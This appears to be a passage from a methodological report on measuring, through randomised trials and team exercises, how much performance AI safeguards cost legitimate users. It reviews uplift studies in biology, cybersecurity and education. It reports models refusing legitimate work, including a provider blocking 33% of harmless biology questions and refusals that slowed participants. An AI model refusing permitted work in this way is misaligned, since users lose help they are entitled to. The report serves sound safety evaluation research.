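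Whoever sponsors a safeguard shouldn't also write the scenario and control the rulings. Joint Forces Command developed the concepts, ran the exercise that tested them and reported the results. Hiring an outside designer only partly solves this problem, since outsiders may want to be hired again and often know less about the work. It also helps to give the opposing side a formal right to record its objections. Van Riper's objections were far more useful than a general complaint that the game was rigged, because he listed each constraint on Red and rated how much it would affect the assessment. For example, he called the pro-Blue news coverage minor and the ban on chemical weapons significant.

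Before play begins, designers should publish the task mix, the attack rate, the horizon, the permitted workarounds and the rules for restarting. Afterwards, they should publish every intervention, the reason for it, and the result before each restart. Van Riper finished his report in August 2002, but the Pentagon didn't release any of it until 2024, when it released part in response to a 2013 request from a researcher at the National Security Archive.

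## Randomised trials and the design of a better exercise

Even a full record of an exercise can't show whether the restricted team did worse because of the restriction or because it was the weaker team. If the organisers let colleagues sit together, most of the security engineers may end up on one team, and their skill will look like an effect of the AI.

Random assignment solves most of this problem. If a coin toss decides which teams get the restricted AI, skilled players, careless players and players who already hate the filter will tend to be split about evenly between the two groups. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 500 people in a trial involving work tasks. It reasons that any later difference between two comparable groups comes from the AI, because only one group had it. Chance can also produce a difference, but researchers can calculate how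 large a difference to expect from chance, which they can't do for the effect of letting friends sit together.

### Three arms and the share of uplift lost

In a trial, an arm is a group of participants who all get the same treatment. Measuring a capability tax takes two arms, one with unrestricted AI and one with restricted AI. A third arm with no AI shows how much the AI was helping in the first place. Then:

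share of uplift lost = (unrestricted − restricted) / (unrestricted − no AI)

Suppose teams average 60 points with the unrestricted AI, 55 with the restricted AI and 40 with no AI. The absolute tax is 5 points and the relative tax is 5/60, or 8.3%. The unrestricted AI's uplift is 20 points, so the restriction removes 5/20, or 25%, of it. If the teams had averaged 54 without AI, the same 5-point tax would have removed 83% of the uplift, and the remaining 1 point might not have justified paying for the restricted AI.

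Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, also recommend three arms for uplift trials, but theirs are people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They express uplift as a ratio, which here would be 60/40 = 1.5 without the restriction and 55/40 = 1.375 with it. An AI-alone arm would be easy to add because it needs no participants, and it would help show whether people make up for the AI's refusals or add problems of their own.

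### What existing trials compared

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on their own in four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

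The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested fairly unrestricted AI, though the models presumably kept whatever caution they had learned in training. No arm had the classifiers switched on. Even if one had, the trial measured no uplift on the main outcome for the classifiers to reduce. If 3 of 77 people in such an arm had succeeded, the formula would have given minus 94% as the share of uplift lost, which is meaningless. METR's first developer trial, in which AI slowed people down, would have had the same problem.

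Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress was more informative. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although these results aren't independent, since people who fail an early step can't reach the later ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also recommends measuring success at several points along the way. An exercise that records only who won the hospital contract would miss this partial progress.

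Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on written and computer-based biology problems, using models with their safeguards on. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio.

In these two trials, the researchers who turned classifiers off found no clear benefit from AI, and those who left safeguards on found a large one. The difference in tasks is a much more likely explanation than safeguards making AI more helpful. To separate the effect of safeguards from the effect of the tasks, a single trial has to include both restricted and unrestricted arms.

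Refusals clearly affected participants in a cybersecurity trial that the research organisation RAND ran for UK AISI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those, or one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The researchers say this made participants less efficient. That is very likely, but they could not measure by how much because the trial had no group with unrestricted AI.

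In all three trials, the tasks stood in for things a malicious beginner might attempt. As with paid red-teaming, performance lost on such tasks wouldn't count as a capability tax.

None of the three compared the same AI with and without its safeguards, and studies in this field usually don't either. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. Fifteen were randomised trials that compared participants who had AI access with a control group, and the median study had 110 participants.

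### A three-arm trial in a school

The closest match to the three-arm design is a study of mathematics lessons, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Some classes practised with books and notes only, some had a plain chat interface to GPT-4, and some had a version with guardrails that gave hints but withheld the answers.

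Students without AI averaged 28 points out of 100 on the practice problems. The plain version raised scores by 13.7 points and the version with guardrails by 36.1. The share of uplift lost is therefore (13.7 − 36.1)/13.7, or minus 164%, because the version with guardrails raised scores more than twice as much. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, since the version with guardrails also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain version got the answer right only 51% of the time.

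Figures in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, can roughly separate the two. For problems on which the plain version made no mistakes, the researchers' statistical model implies gains of 36.2 points with the plain version and 33.7 with guardrails. The guardrails therefore remove about 7% of the gain, a loss that could be due to chance. These problems were probably easier than the rest, so this is only an indication.

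The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the plain version scored 5.4 points below the students who never had AI, and those with guardrails scored 0.4 points below. The formula gives a 93% loss of uplift, but because the uplift was negative, this means the guardrails removed 93% of a harm. Researchers should always publish all three groups' average scores next to the share.

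### A combined design

A trial could take the AI's success rates from benchmarks and use players to find out how people respond when it fails:

1. Fix the restriction and the measure. The organisers choose one restriction, one model version and one main score, such as the share of legitimate jobs a team finishes. They also need to know what else is blocking requests. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, added filters to commercial models and found two combinations that passed a test of telling risky biology requests from harmless ones. In both, the model provider's own refusals did the work, and the added filter contributed nothing or made things slightly worse. On a set of legitimate biology questions, the provider's refusals alone blocked 33% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. An organiser who added a filter to that model would have refusals in the "unrestricted" arm too.

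2. Measure success rates before anyone plays. The organisers run the AI on each kind of task with and without the restriction, and give the adjudicator the results as a fixed table.

3. Assign whole teams at random. Teammates influence one another, so the sample size is the number of teams. Bastani and colleagues likewise based their margins of error on about fifty classes, because they had assigned AI by class. Assignment has to stay random until recruitment ends. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), researchers compared three ways of controlling an AI agent's permissions. When one group lagged behind, they put all later recruits into it. Late recruits may differ from early ones, so the researchers sensibly also report results for the original random sample.

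4. Let each team play both conditions in random order. Each team then serves as its own comparison, which removes most of the difference in skill.

5. Keep adjudicators unaware of the condition where possible. Hong and colleagues gave participants code names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment mixed the two groups' samples before anyone judged them. In an exercise, a clerk could pass on each team's final move without the chat that led to it. The adjudicator would rule on whether the move is allowed, and the clerk would then look up the odds for the team's condition.

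6. Log every ruling with its reason, and any departure from the table. Epstein suggests that evaluations also publish an "adjudication statement", a paragraph explaining how they were graded.

7. Publish the analysis plan before the first game. It should name the main score, the number of teams and what happens to the data if a team drops out. Teams should count in the condition they drew, even if the restriction never triggers. Bastani and colleagues did this for five class sessions that didn't use the assigned tool, for instance because laptops arrived late.

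With the success rates fixed in advance, the exercise measures how much of the loss remains after people adapt. Suppose the table gives the AI a 65% chance of completing a security job without the restriction and a 50% chance with it. Over ten jobs, a team that changes nothing completes an average of 1.5 fewer jobs under the restriction. If the team hands four of the jobs to staff who succeed 60% of the time, it completes an average of 5.4 jobs, and the loss falls to 1.1 jobs.

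People may also not use everything the AI can do. On one molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone scored 49%, while beginners with help from models scored 25%. A restriction could remove abilities that these users weren't using. The table should therefore come from runs that resemble how the players will use the AI, with similar instructions and tools.

If the exercise has attackers, their AI access should stay the same in both conditions. Otherwise a restriction that hinders both sides might appear to have no effect.

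### How many teams

Suppose team scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level. If each team plays only once, the number of teams per arm is:

n = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a 5-point difference, this gives about 142 teams in each arm. If each team plays both conditions and its two scores have a correlation of r, the total number of teams needed is n × (1 − r), where n is the number per arm in the first design. With a correlation of 0.7, about 43 teams are enough.

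| Difference to detect | Teams per arm, playing once | Total teams, playing twice (correlation 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 11 |
| 5 points | 142 | 43 |
| 2 points | 883 | 265 |

Very small trials need a couple more teams than the formula gives. Even the 43-team design is far larger than most exercises. Intelligence Rising ran 43 games in four years, and this design needs 86.

A correlation of 0.7 may also be too high an estimate if dice determine much of the score. When a team attempts ten jobs with a 65% chance each, luck alone gives its completion rate a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. That luck doesn't carry over to the next game. If it accounts for half of the variance in scores, the correlation can't exceed 0.5, and the trial needs at least 71 teams. The organisers can remove much of this luck from the scores by using dice to determine what happens in the game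 but scoring each team on the odds of the jobs it chose. A team that attempts ten jobs at 65% then scores 6.5, however the dice fall.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. Using that level would raise the requirement to about 240 teams per arm, or 72 teams playing twice. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detecting an effect because they worry about missing a dangerous one. Missing a 5-point capability tax is less serious, so an 80% chance seems acceptable for this exercise.

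Failing to find a tax doesn't show that there isn't one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within limits set beforehand. If the true tax were zero, a trial would need about 155 teams per arm, or 47 teams playing twice, to have an 80% chance of showing that the tax is within 5 points of zero.

The share of uplift lost is harder to estimate precisely than the tax. Suppose 43 teams each play both AI conditions, another 43 play without AI, and the averages are exactly 60 with the unrestricted AI, 55 with the restricted AI and 40 without AI. The estimated share lost is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%. That is enough to conclude that the restriction removes some of the uplift and leaves most of it, but not to say much more about the size of the share.

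### Learning between games

An exercise needs far fewer teams if each team plays twice, but people learn from the first game. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes a trial in which the researchers, for this reason, chose not to have developers do the same task both with and without AI.

Two scenarios of similar difficulty would help. The organisers can randomise which scenario and which condition come first, which gives four versions of the schedule. With 44 teams, 11 would play each version.

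Random order also corrects for general improvement between games. Suppose the true tax is 5 points and every team scores 8 points higher in its second game. Teams that start with the restricted AI will show a tax of 13 points, and teams that start with the unrestricted AI will show minus 3. The average is 5, which is the true tax.

Averaging the two orders doesn't cancel out the effect of practice if teams learn more from one condition than the other. Suppose the true tax is 5 points, and teams improve by 8 points after playing with the restricted AI but by only 4 after playing with the unrestricted one. The two orders then give taxes of 13 and 1, and their average of 7 overstates the true tax by 2 points. The school trial suggests this could happen, because students who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse on their own afterwards. Habits can carry over too. A team that got used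 to doing without the AI might keep avoiding security work after the filter is removed.

The organisers can check for this by comparing first games only, since nothing has carried over into them. But with 43 teams, that comparison has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it would detect only a large problem. If a pilot suggests the carry-over is serious, it would be safer to have each team play once and recruit many more teams.

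### Players who guess the condition

Hong and colleagues could not hide from participants whether they had AI, and Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a language model. Hiding a restriction is easier, because both conditions can use the same model and the same screen. Players will still notice a refusal, but if few requests are blocked, many teams may be unsure which version they have.

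The organisers should tell every team that safeguards may block some requests, and ask the players after each game which version they think they had. If the players guess no better than chance, their beliefs about the version probably didn't cause the difference in scores. Asking the adjudicators the same question would show whether they had worked out which version each team had.

The trial could still be useful if players guessed correctly which version they had. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers have to decide whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. Users of a real product usually know that it has safeguards, so a trial meant to predict their output should let players know too. A trial meant to isolate the filter's direct effect should try to hide it. Telling half the teams which version they have would separate the filter's direct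 effect from the effect of knowing about it, but detecting a 5-point change in the tax from this knowledge would take about four times as many teams.

Players' opinions of an AI they didn't have are weak evidence of how useful it would have been. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI grew more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less. Teams with a restricted AI might overrate the unrestricted version in the same way.

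Some players will also use an AI they aren't supposed to have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools after hours. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and blocked AI sites, but four of the 76 people in the group without AI still admitted to using it occasionally. If players in the restricted condition secretly use another company's model, the tax will look smaller than it is. The organisers could permit other models as a realistic workaround, but they would have to record their use.

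### The ethics and cost of unrestricted access

Most organisers can't remove a company's safeguards themselves, so they would need help from the company, which has an interest in the result. Paskov and colleagues report that contracts can protect researchers' right to publish, though whether researchers can get such terms depends on their bargaining power.

The unrestricted arm can keep any restrictions that aren't being tested. For example, a trial of a cybersecurity filter can leave the biology filter on. Players can do legitimate tasks on supplied computers disconnected from outside systems, while staff watch the logs. An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models without classifiers. A separate group of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. For the most dangerous subjects, the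 organisers may decide that estimating the tax doesn't justify giving dozens of players this access, and rely on automated tests instead.

Keeping the AI the same throughout a trial is also difficult. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the participants with AI got access to both. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more often while a study was being prepared, although its name had not changed. Such a change would be especially damaging in a trial that tests the effect of refusals, so the developer should guarantee a fixed version, and the organisers should run both conditions over the same dates.

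If a team has four players and a game takes four hours, 43 teams playing twice need 1,376 hours of players' time. At $50 an hour, the rate METR paid in its second trial, paying the players would cost about $69,000, not counting staff, computing or a no-AI arm. With 142 teams per arm, it would cost about $227,000.

A trial's results may not stay useful for long. In RAND's cybersecurity trial, almost nobody finished the harder challenges, even with 2025 chatbots and eight hours to work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents with the capabilities of April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. By the time RAND published the human results in May, they were already out of date as a guide to what a beginner could do with AI.

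Developers could get some of the same information more cheaply when they relax a safeguard. One researcher in Paskov and colleagues' study recommended using phased product launches, in which some customers get a change before others. If a developer chose the order at random, it could compare customers who already had the relaxed safeguard with those still waiting for it. The comparison would cover real work by far more people than any exercise could include, and nobody would get access that the developer wasn't already planning to give them. But it would work only for safeguards that the developer had already decided to relax.
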